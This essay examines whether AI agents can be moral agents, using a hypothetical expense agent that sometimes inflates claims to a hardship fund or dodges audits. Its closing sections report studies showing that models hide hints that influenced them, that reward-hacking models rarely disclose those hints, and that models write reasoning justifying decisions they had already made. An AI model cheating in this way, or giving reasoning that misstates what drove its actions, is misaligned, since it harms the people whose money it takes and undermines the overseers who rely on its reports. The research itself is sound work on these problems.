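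Psychopaths are the closest real example of a being that reasons without moral feeling, and both sides cite them. They can discuss what others consider wrong but show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes this as evidence that intelligence without moral feeling is not enough for moral agency, and cites research suggesting that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous. Semler replies that psychopaths might understand morality and not care about it, which would make them moral agents who are bad, or that they might fall short of moral agency because of their problems with self-control and planning. Since psychopaths are sentient and have several impairments at once, they are weak evidence about a being that reasons well and feels nothing.

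Véliz's examples mostly involve pain, where her argument about understanding is strongest. Someone may not need to have suffered to understand what is wrong with a false expense claim. The employer may be a large company that is barely affected by the loss, and the wrong consists partly in deceiving it. Semler argues that concepts such as equality don't depend on feeling, and the same could be true of accuracy. An unfeeling system might then understand dishonesty quite well but cruelty rather badly.

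Véliz also claims that nothing without feelings can value anything, which would still exclude such a system. Semler replies that it could desire other people's welfare, if a desire is a state that plays a certain role in producing action. So they disagree about whether caring about something is a feeling or a way of functioning. List's account of choice already assumes that it is a way of functioning, and few people who think it is a feeling will be convinced that his expense agent is a moral agent, however well it predicts what honesty requires.

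A machine could be conscious, and an argument from the absence of feeling would not apply to one that had feelings. Véliz says she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she sees too little evidence to think they do. She suspects that feeling requires a body, possibly a biological one. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, examines a similar position that he calls the Organic view, on which robots based on current computing technology lack properties of living things that full moral agency requires. If either view is right, a better training method won't make these systems full moral agents.

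### Borrowed goals

Some critics object more to where a machine's goals came from than to what goes on inside it. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents". She means that they are not morally neutral, because people design them for certain purposes and they affect what people can do, but that they never act alone.

Johnson tests computers against a standard account of action. A moral agent has mental states, including an intention to act, and these cause outward behavior that affects somebody who can be helped or harmed. When an AI expense agent inflates a claim to the hardship fund, its internal states cause it to submit a form, which takes money from sick colleagues. Johnson would agree that this meets every requirement except having mental states. She denies that computers have these, and says that even if we could describe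 them as having beliefs and desires, they would lack an "intending to act".

To explain this, Johnson imagines two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both have a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. In Johnson's view, John formed an intention to act and Jack didn't, and this difference comes from their freedom. She admits that such freedom is somewhat mysterious. She also considers whether an unpredictable neural network might have it, and answers that we have no way of knowing whether the network would be free in the morally relevant sense. This is a reason to be unsure whether computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that they never can be.

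Johnson's account of how people and machines act together is more persuasive. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. The explosion differs from a rockfall because people designed the mine to explode under pressure and put it there, even though nobody was operating it and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but they took that risk, and their ignorance doesn't make the program an independent agent. A company that deploys an expense agent without knowing how it will treat unaudited claims is in a similar position.

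The comparison with a landmine leaves out how the expense agent came to behave as it does. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish passive dispositions, such as a vase's fragility, from abilities that an agent acquires by practice, such as playing chess or reasoning about morality. Someone learning chess, for example, tries moves, sees what happens and adjusts. They argue that older, rule-based programs have only passive dispositions, while reinforcement-learning systems can have acquired abilities, although these differ from human ones. On this view, the expense agent falls somewhere between the landmine and the clerk.

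The debate about programming began with simpler machines. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020), an essay by a student at McGill University, describes PERI, a robot that belonged to the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord. PERI could hold on to a ball that represented the Earth or drop it. Bringsjord argued that the moral choice belonged to the people controlling PERI, since it only did what it was programmed to do. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, thinks a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Simon reports that Sullins replied to Bringsjord, much as List does to his critics, that people's beliefs and goals also come from outside, through culture and education.

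Simon answers that parents don't choose all of a child's genes, whereas programmers determine everything a robot can do. The claim about programmers may have been true of PERI, but it isn't true of a system trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers choose the training tasks and the reward function, but training sets the system's billions of parameters, and the developers often can't say what a particular parameter does.

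One could make the argument stricter by requiring that a moral agent have some goals that no human intended it to have. But suppose a clerk is honest because his mother wanted an honest son and brought him up carefully. His honesty is still his own, and nobody would withhold credit from him until he developed a goal she didn't want. The expense agent most likely to meet this requirement is one whose training went wrong, and it can't be right that a system becomes a moral agent that way. If the company wanted an honest agent and got one that dodges audits, no human intended its goal of avoiding detection, so it would meet the requirement. An agent that had learned to care about accuracy, as its developers intended, would not.

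A defender of the requirement can say that an accidental goal isn't the agent's own either, because the agent has to be able to examine its goals and keep or reject them. Véliz argues similarly. She accepts that genes and culture program people too, but she thinks people can use their feelings to change the program, as when someone with a religious upbringing becomes dissatisfied and starts to live differently. If so, the source of the goals matters much less than whether the system can revise them, which was Sripada's concern, and whether it needs feelings to do so.

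A better reason to think that an AI system's goals are borrowed is that its developers keep control of them. A company can restore an earlier version of its agent when it dislikes what the agent has become, or run a thousand copies to see which is the most obedient, while a mother can do neither with her son. If the company could replace the agent's honesty overnight with a preference for generous claims, the agent's continued honesty depends largely on the company. But this is a fact about how companies treat these systems. A clerk whose employer had a drug that could change his values would be in the same danger, and he would still be a moral agent until someone used the drug on him.

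### Blaming a system that may not deserve it

If any of these arguments succeeds, it seems pointless to blame an AI system for what it does. Véliz agrees, and thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom and can't miss it. She also shares Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari's worry that people would blame AI systems to escape responsibility, which she thinks would encourage careless design and deployment.

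Altehenger and Menges (2024) disagree in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, arguing that blaming people serves important functions and that blaming AI systems could serve many of the same ones. This gives us a pro tanto reason to extend blame to AI, meaning a real reason that other considerations could outweigh. The philosopher Bradford Cokelet says in *Should We Blame AI?*, a podcast episode about the paper, that their case holds whether or not the systems are blameworthy.

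When a manager blames a clerk for padding a claim, she may get him to stop, show his colleagues that the rule is serious, and acknowledge that he wronged the people whose money he took. Blaming the expense agent may have similar effects, none of which requires it to feel ashamed. If she tells the agent that it cheated the hardship fund, and it keeps her criticism in its notes, it may file the next claim honestly. Employees who read the exchange will learn what the company expects, and the sick colleagues may be glad that somebody called it cheating rather than a processing error.

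It is less clear that the manager needs to blame the agent to get them. She could correct the agent, publish the rule and apologise to the fund while regarding the agent as faulty software. People who blame a wrongdoer usually also mean that the wrongdoer should have known better and cared more. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue in a separate paper that this can be true of an AI system. On the theory they use, people deserve blame for actions that express a poor "quality of will", such as indifference to others, and they think an AI system's behaviour can express something of this kind. An agent that understood what the hardship fund was for and took from it anyway might qualify. Sripada would object that an agent with the wrong reward function couldn't knowingly and competently have cared about the fund. But people do blame a clerk for caring only about money.

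Véliz's worry about carelessness remains, but people can blame the agent without excusing the company. When a clerk cheats the fund, people may blame both him and the manager who never checked his claims. They have an additional reason to blame both the agent and the company when an expense agent cheats, because the agent has no money of its own and somebody else will have to repay the fund.

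## Whether chance in the policy adds to choice or takes from it

Given the same receipts and the same scores, the expense agent would file an honest claim 999 times out of 1,000 and take money from the hardship fund once, depending on a random draw. If the draw excuses the agent for taking the money, it also removes the agent's credit for the honest claims. Philosophers raise the same problem about people. If nothing settles in advance what a person will do, it is hard to see how her action can be up to her.

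### Replaying a decision

Peter van Inwagen argues that we don't control our actions if determinism is true (the Consequence Argument), and also that we are no better off if it is false. Buchak sets out the second argument, called the rollback argument, in *Free Acts and Chance*. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, and neither the past nor the laws of nature determine what she will do. She lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision and replays events many times. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so the share of lies seems to be settling at about 30%.

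Buchak breaks the argument into three steps:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of lies will almost certainly settle at a definite number as the replays continue.
2. If it would settle at that number, then that number was the probability that she would lie the first time.
3. If an action has a definite probability beforehand, the agent doesn't perform it freely.

*Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (2020) quotes van Inwagen's simplest case, in which Alice lies in about half the replays. An observer who had watched 726 of them could hardly avoid the impression that mere chance would determine the result of the 727th.

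Buchak rejects the first step, that the share of lies has to settle. It has to settle only if a lie has the same probability in every replay, which assumes that a lie has a probability, and the argument was supposed to prove that. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Someone who believes in free will could therefore hold that free choices have no definite probability.

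A defender of the expense agent can't say this, because the agent works by computing a probability for each action. The first two steps are therefore true of it by design, and only the third is still open to dispute. An engineer can also run the test that only God could run on Alice, by restoring the model, the receipts and the agent's notes and letting the agent file the claim again. In a million replays, she should find about 1,000 inflated claims, give or take about 60.

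Pruss (2022) argues that a settled share is no evidence against Alice's having control, because every other result the replays could give is either neutral or counts against her control. Evidence can't count against a hypothesis whichever way it turns out, so a settled share must be neutral or count in favour. This is a good reason not to infer much from the number alone. The engineer could have calculated the expense agent's number without any replays, and it would be more useful to find out what that number depends on.

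### Pseudo-random seeds

The engineer must first decide whether returning to the same moment includes restoring the seed behind the computer's "random" numbers. A toy formula multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can predict these numbers, even though they look patternless. Real generators use much larger numbers and convert the results to values between 0 and 1. The system might then inflate the claim if the value is below 0.001 and file honestly otherwise.

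Every replay with the same seed ends in the same claim, so she will find the one inflated claim in a thousand only if she changes the seed each time. The rollback argument applies only to undetermined choices, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed seed. List would add that the inflated claim and the uninflated one are both still possible at the level of agency.

But the seed has nothing to do with the receipts or with what the agent is trying to achieve, so relative to the agent's beliefs and goals, the result is still as much a matter of luck as a coin toss. Replacing the generator with a physically random source, such as electronic noise, would not change the rate or give the agent more control over the result.

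The seed does matter to other people. An investigator who has it can reproduce the run that went wrong. An employee who got hold of it could wait until the next number was below 0.001 and then submit her receipts. The inflated claim would then be her doing, even though the agent computed the same probabilities as usual.

### Trying for either outcome

Some philosophers accept that chance plays a part in free choices but deny that it does much to undermine them. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, defends libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism.

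Kane imagines an assassin whose arm may waver because of undetermined events in his nervous system. If he hits the prime minister anyway, he is guilty, because he did what he was trying to do. Kane then imagines three assassins, with a 50%, an 80% and a 100% chance of success. If all three succeed, it would be absurd to give the first assassin half the third one's sentence. Chance reduced the first assassin's control over whether he would succeed, but it did not make him less responsible once he had.

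This reply also applies to the expense agent's honest claims. If the agent aims at accuracy and files 48 euros for a 48-euro fare, it did what it was trying to do, and a small risk of failure doesn't change that. The inflated claim is different, because an agent that aims at accuracy and draws an inflated claim has failed merely by chance. Kane says the same of the assassin if he misses, since he had no wish to fail.

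Kane thinks free will requires cases in which the agent succeeds whichever way things go. His example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help the victim and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that she is trying to make both choices at once, through two networks of neurons that each create noise hindering the other. Whichever choice she makes, she will have overcome an obstacle and done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

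An expense agent might also have conflicting goals, such as filing accurate claims and getting employees as much money as possible. An accurate claim would then serve one goal and an inflated claim the other, so inflating a claim would no longer be simply a failure to do what it aimed to do. But the businesswoman's noise comes from her own opposing desire, which is why Kane can describe the outcome as the result of her struggle. The expense agent's goals set only the odds, and the random number that decides the outcome comes from a generator that neither goal affects.

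Kane's account of the businesswoman is controversial. The philosopher Neil Campbell reports that some critics find it incoherent to try to do two incompatible things at once. Others object that the account makes her responsible for too much, because she also tried to do the thing she didn't do. On Kane's account, an expense agent with divided aims would likewise have tried to inflate every claim it filed honestly.

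### Luck as a limit on control

In *Two Libertarian Theories*, Mele (2017) argues that libertarians should give up Kane's double efforts and adopt a view Mele calls "daring", on which nothing determines a free choice at any time before the agent makes it. Mele isn't a libertarian himself and is undecided about whether free will is compatible with determinism.

Mele's own work shows why this is daring. In one of his stories, Bob decides at noon to cheat, but in another possible world with the same past and the same laws of nature, he decides at noon to do the right thing. Nothing about Bob before noon explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Mele points out that having Bob's efforts settle the matter 200 milliseconds earlier only moves the luck back by the same amount. Similarly, if an expense agent randomly samples some unusual words in its working notes, and so forms and carries out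 a plan to inflate the claim, the plan explains the filing but is itself a result of luck.

Mele argues in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) that luck limits an agent's control without removing it. Bob still acts on his own reasons, and his past choices have affected how likely he is to cheat. A man who has often given in to small temptations is partly responsible for how likely he is to give in to the next one.

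The first half of this answer fits a stochastic policy well. The agent's scores set the odds for each random draw, and an agent that inflates 0.1% of claims is more reliably honest than one that inflates half. The second half fits badly because, although an agent's past actions change its odds during training, the developers' reward function determines the direction of the change, and the agent usually has no opportunity to notice a bad habit and resist it. An agent would be more like Bob if it read through its old filings, found an inflated one and wrote itself a rule to check every total twice.

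Shabo takes the objection further in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish an undetermined action from an openly randomised outcome that nobody would call an exercise of free will. Libertarians can at least reply that nobody knows exactly how people make decisions. But the expense agent's developers know that its action is openly randomised, because they wrote the code that draws it. The draw contributes nothing that a roulette wheel couldn't, so anyone who wants to call the action a choice has to appeal to the scores.

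### What randomness does to reasons

In *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, Kokko (2023) argues that List does not answer the luck objection. Kokko is discussing List's earlier work on people, but List's paper on AI uses the same theory and mostly addresses the opposite worry, that a deterministic machine has no options.

If you correctly see that you have good reasons to choose A over B, but those reasons don't determine your choice, you may still choose B. Kokko argues that if indeterminism has any effect here, it makes you less responsive to your reasons. A one-in-a-million chance of choosing B would make almost no practical difference, but any difference it made would be for the worse.

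List and Rabinowicz tried to deal with this by requiring that a person endorse a free choice. Kokko asks whether a person could still do something she didn't endorse, given everything about her psychology. If she could, it is a matter of luck whether she acts freely. On this reading, it was luck that Martin Luther stood by his views. If she couldn't, her psychology determines her choice, and List says determinism at that level would rule out freedom. Kokko thinks List should accept that her psychology determines her choice. Several options have to be open before the agent weighs them, but its reasons should then determine which one it takes.

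An expense agent with its temperature set to zero is built in roughly this way. It can file either claim, and its scores determine which one it files. At a temperature of 1, it sometimes files the claim with the lower score. By Kokko's standard, an operator who lowers the temperature gives the agent more control over what it does, provided that its scores represent its reasons. This seems right for a choice between honesty and fraud. It matters less when the agent is choosing between two equally clear ways to word a claim, because picking one at random does no harm.

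Sripada also thinks that randomness only makes an agent less predictable, without making its reward function any less fixed. He imagines an agent that takes the action its learning recommends with probability x and the alternative with probability 1 − x. If such an agent is rewarded for inflating claims and x is 0.999, it will file about one honest claim in a thousand, and nobody would praise it for that one. By the same reasoning, one random inflated claim from an agent that otherwise aims at accuracy is poor evidence that it is dishonest.

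List thinks that a predictable choice can still be free, and he disagrees with earlier writers on AI who connected free will with unpredictability.

Sripada's example is cruder than most stochastic policies, though, because his agent is equally likely to take the alternative whether that means overstating a fare by one euro or by a thousand. Under the softmax, the probabilities can vary with the strength of the reasons, as the graded agent's do.

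### The argument from temperature

An operator can cut the expense agent's wrong-action rate about a thousandfold by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5, which doesn't change the scores it gives to actions. If an agent's character is what it has learned to favour and how strongly, then its character hasn't changed either, so the rate alone can't measure it.

Conversely, agents with different scores can have the same rate, because the rate depends only on the score difference divided by the temperature.

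| Score difference | Rate at temperature 0.5 | Rate at temperature 1 | Rate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 | 0.1% | 3% | 15% |
| 6.9 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |
| 13.8 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

The three entries of 0.1% belong to agents that favour honesty to very different degrees. An employer who saw only their filings would think them equally honest.

The best reply is that the scores belong to the agent and the temperature is a circumstance, like tiredness. A clerk makes more mistakes at the end of a double shift, and a sensible manager takes the shift into account when she judges him. She doesn't conclude that his record says nothing about him. In the two-action example, she could even correct for the circumstance exactly. If p is the wrong-action rate, the score difference is

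Δ = T × ln((1 − p)/p)

so anyone who knows the temperature can work back from the rate to the scores.

This reply lets the rate count as evidence, but only for someone who also knows the temperature, which concedes the main point. The comparison with tiredness is also limited, because a clerk has a rested state in which he is most himself, and it isn't obvious which temperature would be the equivalent for a machine. The temperature used in training is a reasonable candidate. But doubling both the scores and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so a score difference of 6.9 isn't an absolute quantity of honesty. A tired clerk can also notice that he is tired and check his work again, whereas the expense agent may have no way to find out its temperature.

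A language model samples every word of its notes as well as the final figure. A higher temperature can lead it to write something odd early on and then reason from it, so the setting may affect both how it thinks about a claim and what it files, as tiredness does in people.

These difficulties affect comparisons between cases less than they affect a single rate. When its temperature rises, the graded agent is still most honest where honesty matters most, and rescaling all its score differences keeps them in the same proportions to one another. Any evidence of character in the filings is more likely to be in this pattern than in the total.

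The operator has a character too. If she raises the temperature to get livelier prose, the agent will exaggerate more claims, and she is the one who could have known that it would. In a related case from Buchak's discussion of chance, Alice has a definite probability of lying once Mary has freely done something. People who think chance excludes freedom will presumably say that Alice doesn't lie freely. The operator is in Mary's position whenever she chooses a temperature.

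### Chance in training and in the world

Even at a temperature of zero, an agent's behavior may depend heavily on chance, because random draws helped produce its scores. During training, an agent has to try various actions to find out what rewards they bring, which developers call exploration.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for an honest claim, 2 for an inflated claim that the auditor misses, and −10 for one that she catches. She catches one in ten, so an inflated claim earns 0.8 on average and honesty is the better policy. But a new agent has a 59% chance of getting away with its first five inflated claims. If the auditor catches one copy of the agent at its first attempt and misses another copy five times in a row, the two may have quite different scores at the end of a short training run. Longer training would probably correct the difference, but until then the copy that escaped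 would be less honest through bad luck, and lowering its temperature might make it inflate every claim.

People have this kind of luck too. A clerk whose manager catches his first padded expense claim may become more honest than one whose manager was on holiday. Kane calls some early choices "self-forming actions", undetermined choices through which people shape the character they later act from, and he thinks nobody is ultimately responsible for anything without them. Random early actions during exploration also shape an agent's later policy. But at the start of training the agent has few aims, if any, for its actions to express, and it isn't torn between them as the businesswoman is. The reward then determines which actions it learns to repeat.

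Chance can also affect what happens after the agent has acted. The expense agent may file a claim for 48 euros, and a fault in the payment system may turn it into 480. Or it may inflate a claim that the auditor happens to check that afternoon, so the company loses nothing. These accidents change how much harm follows, but not what the agent did. An evaluator who measured the wrong-action rate by money lost would count the first case and miss the second.

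### Choosing to randomise

Sometimes a person leaves a decision to chance for a good reason. Suppose the hardship fund has 500 euros left, and two equally sick colleagues have each asked for all of it. The manager tosses a coin. The coin settles who gets the money, but she decided to toss it and what each result would mean. She can justify either result because both colleagues had an equal claim.

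Suppose a clerk draws a number from 1 to 1,000 every morning and pads his expenses if it is 1. He also chose to randomise, but he had no good reason to make cheating a possible outcome. He has done something wrong even on the mornings when he draws a different number, because he was prepared to cheat.

Unlike both of them, the expense agent didn't decide to draw its actions at random or to include inflating a claim among the possible results. Its developers and operators made those decisions, often for respectable reasons, such as wanting varied text or wanting the agent to discover better actions in training. So they have to justify leaving a one-in-a-thousand chance of fraud in the policy when they could have lowered the temperature or added a shield. Baum and colleagues' rescue agent picks at random between two duties when neither has priority. Its draw is easier to justify because it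 would otherwise do nothing, but that reason also came from the designers.

An agent that uses tools could have its own reason to randomise. Suppose it has time to recheck only 50 of the day's claims. It writes in its notes that employees shouldn't be able to guess which ones, then calls a random-number program to pick them. Kokko's objection doesn't apply here, because the agent has reasons to pick at random and the draw carries them out. By List's conditions, the agent may well have chosen to randomise, and it would have had the same reason to accept any other 50 claims. The program might even use the same generator that picks the agent's own words. But when that generator produces an inflated claim, the result doesn't carry out any earlier decision by the agent.

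## Whether a sampled action can be deliberate

An agent that writes down why it should recheck claims at random, and then does so, has apparently thought about what to do. The simpler versions of the expense agent only take in a receipt, compute two scores and sample an action. Many people would say this isn't a choice, because choice requires deliberation and these agents don't deliberate.

### Aristotle on choice

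The idea that choice requires deliberation goes back at least to Aristotle, who distinguishes voluntary actions from chosen ones in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. An action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances. Children and animals can act voluntarily, but they don't choose. The same is true of adults who act on the spur of the moment, because choice involves reason and thought.

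In Aristotle's account, deliberation works backwards from an end. A doctor who wants to heal a patient asks what would heal him, then what would bring that about, and so on until she reaches something she can do now. If a step is impossible, for instance because it needs money she can't get, she gives up that line of thought. People deliberate only about things that their own efforts can affect and whose outcome is unclear, so they deliberate about medicine and navigation but not about how to write the letters of the alphabet. When the doctor has decided what to do, she wants to do it because of her deliberation. Aristotle therefore defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

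He adds that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. This helps the case that a machine could choose, because a system whose developers fixed its goal could still deliberate about how to achieve it. But an expense agent that only computes two scores doesn't work back from its goal to the available means, so by this definition it doesn't choose, even if it rarely inflates a claim.

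### Virtue without time to think

The definition used against machines here also seems to exclude some of the best human conduct. Aristotle himself says that staying calm in a sudden alarm shows more bravery than staying calm in an expected danger. People can prepare for an expected danger by calculation, but their response to a sudden one has to come from their character.

The same seems true of honesty. Suppose a cashier gives a clerk 50 euros too much in change, and the clerk hands it back immediately. His colleague would also hand it back, but only after working out whether anybody would notice. The colleague has deliberated more, but few people would think him more honest.

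Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, sets out the conflict as three claims that can't obviously all be true:

1. Virtuous actions involve practical wisdom.
2. People can perform virtuous actions without deliberating.
3. Practical wisdom involves choice based on deliberation.

One possible reply is that the clerk deliberated unconsciously. Finnigan finds no evidence that Aristotle had such an idea. She also doubts that the idea would explain much, because unlimited unconscious deliberation might have to consider everything the clerk knows, and there is no reason to expect that to be fast.

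Finnigan thinks it more plausible, though not free of problems, that the deliberation happened earlier. The clerk may once have thought about what he owes other people and committed himself to honesty, so he needn't think about it again at the till. Finnigan compares this with planning to cycle to a temple in Kyoto. The plan rules out roads that lead elsewhere, so the cyclist doesn't have to consider them at each junction.

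An expense agent's filings could be the result of earlier deliberation if the agent had compared the reasons for and against rounding fares up, written itself a rule against it, and kept the rule in its notes to follow later. The filings of an agent shaped only by rewards would not be, because although its developers may have deliberated about honesty, the agent itself did not.

Requiring earlier deliberation may still be too strict. Huckleberry Finn concluded on reflection that he should turn Jim in, so no deliberate commitment lay behind his decision to help, yet Arpaly thinks he deserves credit. Considering a reason is also an act, and a person who had to deliberate before considering each one could never begin. At some point she must simply notice that a claim would mislead her employer and respond to that. A lack of deliberation therefore doesn't prove that an agent fails to respond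 to moral reasons.

### Habit and planning

Researchers in reinforcement learning make a related distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it after seeing the reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction. Suppose an expense agent values inflating a claim at 1 and has a learning rate of 0.1. The auditor catches an inflated claim, and the reward is −10. The new value is 1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1), or −0.1. The agent is now less likely to inflate such a claim, but the value contains no information about the auditor, the employer or the lie.

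A model-based learner uses stored information about what leads to what to predict the results of different actions. If it learns that audits have stopped, it can work out immediately that inflated claims will go unpunished. A model-free learner has to file inflated claims to discover this. The model-based learner is more flexible, but in this case the model-free learner, which acts from habit, stays honest for longer.

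Animals seem to use both kinds of learning. Hungry rats can learn to press a lever for food. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, describes rats that kept pressing the lever after they had eaten their fill, because brain lesions had stopped their model-based system from guiding them.

In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman used this distinction to explain human moral judgement. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person to save five. Cushman proposed that model-based learning inclines people to save the five in both cases, and that model-free learning inclines them against the push because pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, whereas flipping switches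 has not. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which people performed pretend harmful actions, such as smacking a baby doll against a table. They showed physical signs of aversion even though they knew they were hurting nobody, and the signs were stronger in people who performed the actions than in people who watched.

If Cushman is right, some of the moral judgements people hold most firmly come from a process like the one that trains a simple expense agent. Ayars makes three criticisms of Cushman's theory.

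Aversion isn't moral judgement. Ayars imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee at his favourite café when an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam's model-free system should sharply lower the value of going to cafés, and he may never go to one again. But he won't think going is wrong, or feel guilty if he goes. The people who smacked the doll presumably didn't think they had done anything wrong either. Ayars suggests that moral judgement also requires recognising that an action breaks a moral rule.

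Ayars also finds little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements. A study of 8,778 volunteers found men only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in the footbridge case, even though boys generally experience and watch more violence than girls. Children as young as three condemn the push, and people condemn it just as much if the man is pushed with a long pole, an unusual way to hurt someone.

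Ayars's last criticism concerns intention. People tend to judge a harm more severely if the agent uses it as a means than if it is a side effect. Cushman says this is because people learn a negative value for adopting "harm a person" as a step in a plan. Ayars replies that this explanation depends on assumptions he hasn't defended.

An expense agent with a low score for inflating claims may be in Sam's position. Its score shows that inflated claims went badly in training, not that the agent regards them as wrong. The clerk who hands back the change may also be acting from habit, so habit alone isn't the problem. The difference is what the habit responds to. If he would keep the money after learning that the cashier meant it as a gift, his habit responds to whether the money is his.

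Model-free training can produce more than habits. Burr and Keeling warn in *Building machines that learn and think about morality* that the distinction between habit and deliberation doesn't correspond neatly to the one between model-free and model-based learning. A developer can train a language model with REINFORCE, which doesn't require a model of the environment, and the trained model can still write out the likely consequences of a claim before filing it.

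### Reasoning before acting

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Call the reasoning z. The model draws z first, one token at a time, and then draws an action given both the situation and what it has written. The overall probability of an action is the sum over every chain of reasoning it might have written:

π(a|s) = Σ P(z|s) · P(a|s,z)

P(z|s) is the chance that the AI writes reasoning z in situation s, and P(a|s,z) is the chance that it then takes action a. A wrong action can therefore arise in the reasoning or in the step from the reasoning to the action.

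Suppose two expense agents each inflate 0.1% of claims to the hardship fund. The overlooking agent usually writes that an inflated claim would take money from sick colleagues, and whenever it writes this, it files honestly. Once in a thousand times, it fails to mention this harm and inflates the claim. The fumbling agent always notices the harm and concludes that it should file honestly, but once in a thousand times it samples an inflated figure when it fills in the form.

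| Agent | Chance of missing the moral consideration | Chance of inflating if it misses it | Chance of inflating if it notices it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking | 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Fumbling | 0% | Never arises | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the written reasoning accurately reflects what each agent recognises, the overlooking agent fails to recognise a reason, and the fumbling agent recognises it but fails to act on it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, these are failures of receptivity and reactivity respectively.

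An engineer could tell the agents apart by saving the reasoning from an inflated claim and repeatedly resampling only the final step. The overlooking agent would inflate the claim every time, and the fumbling agent about once in a thousand times. The agents also need different repairs. A reminder to consider who pays might help the overlooking agent, but the fumbling agent already considers this and needs a check that the figure on the form matches the one in its notes.

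Neither agent deliberately cheats the fund. The overlooking agent may deliberate about the claim, but not about whether to take money from sick colleagues. Aristotle thinks people act involuntarily if they don't know the particular circumstances and regret what they did, but he blames people who don't know what they ought to do. So an agent that overlooked which fund was paying has a better excuse than one that knew which fund it was but didn't see why that mattered. The fumbling agent deliberated well, but its action didn't match what it had decided.

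Once in a thousand times, a third agent might write that the inflated claim would rob sick colleagues, decide to file it anyway, and do so. It would act wrongly as often as the other two, but its wrong actions would be the best candidates for deliberate wrongdoing, provided that its reasoning actually caused them.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

The formula doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects the action. If P(a|s,z) is the same for every z, the agent would be equally likely to take each action whatever it wrote. The reasoning might also leave out something that did affect the action. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

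In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer the user had suggested or information the model wasn't supposed to have. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

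Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rates depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

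Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A keyword search can't establish this, because a model can mention a hint without recognising that it changed the answer. But the difference does suggest that the notes are a better record of what a model considered than its explanation to the user.

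These studies show that written reasoning can be incomplete, not that it has no effect. An AI agent handling expenses might work out an exchange rate, and that reasoning would affect the claim, but it might also round the total up because the employee is a friend of the manager. If its notes never mention the friendship, the agent may have deliberated about the exchange rate but not about favouring a friend. People often fail to notice what influenced them, and we don't conclude from this that they never deliberate.

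### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A more serious possibility is that the model has already decided by the time it starts to write. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such decisions in two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call an outside tool. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict this decision from the model's internal activity just before it wrote its first word of reasoning.

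They measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model calls a tool than to one in which it doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three. Its early predictions matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

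Esakkiraja and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from calling a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the models' reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. The unaltered model responded that it couldn't play the song, while the altered model produced reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100.

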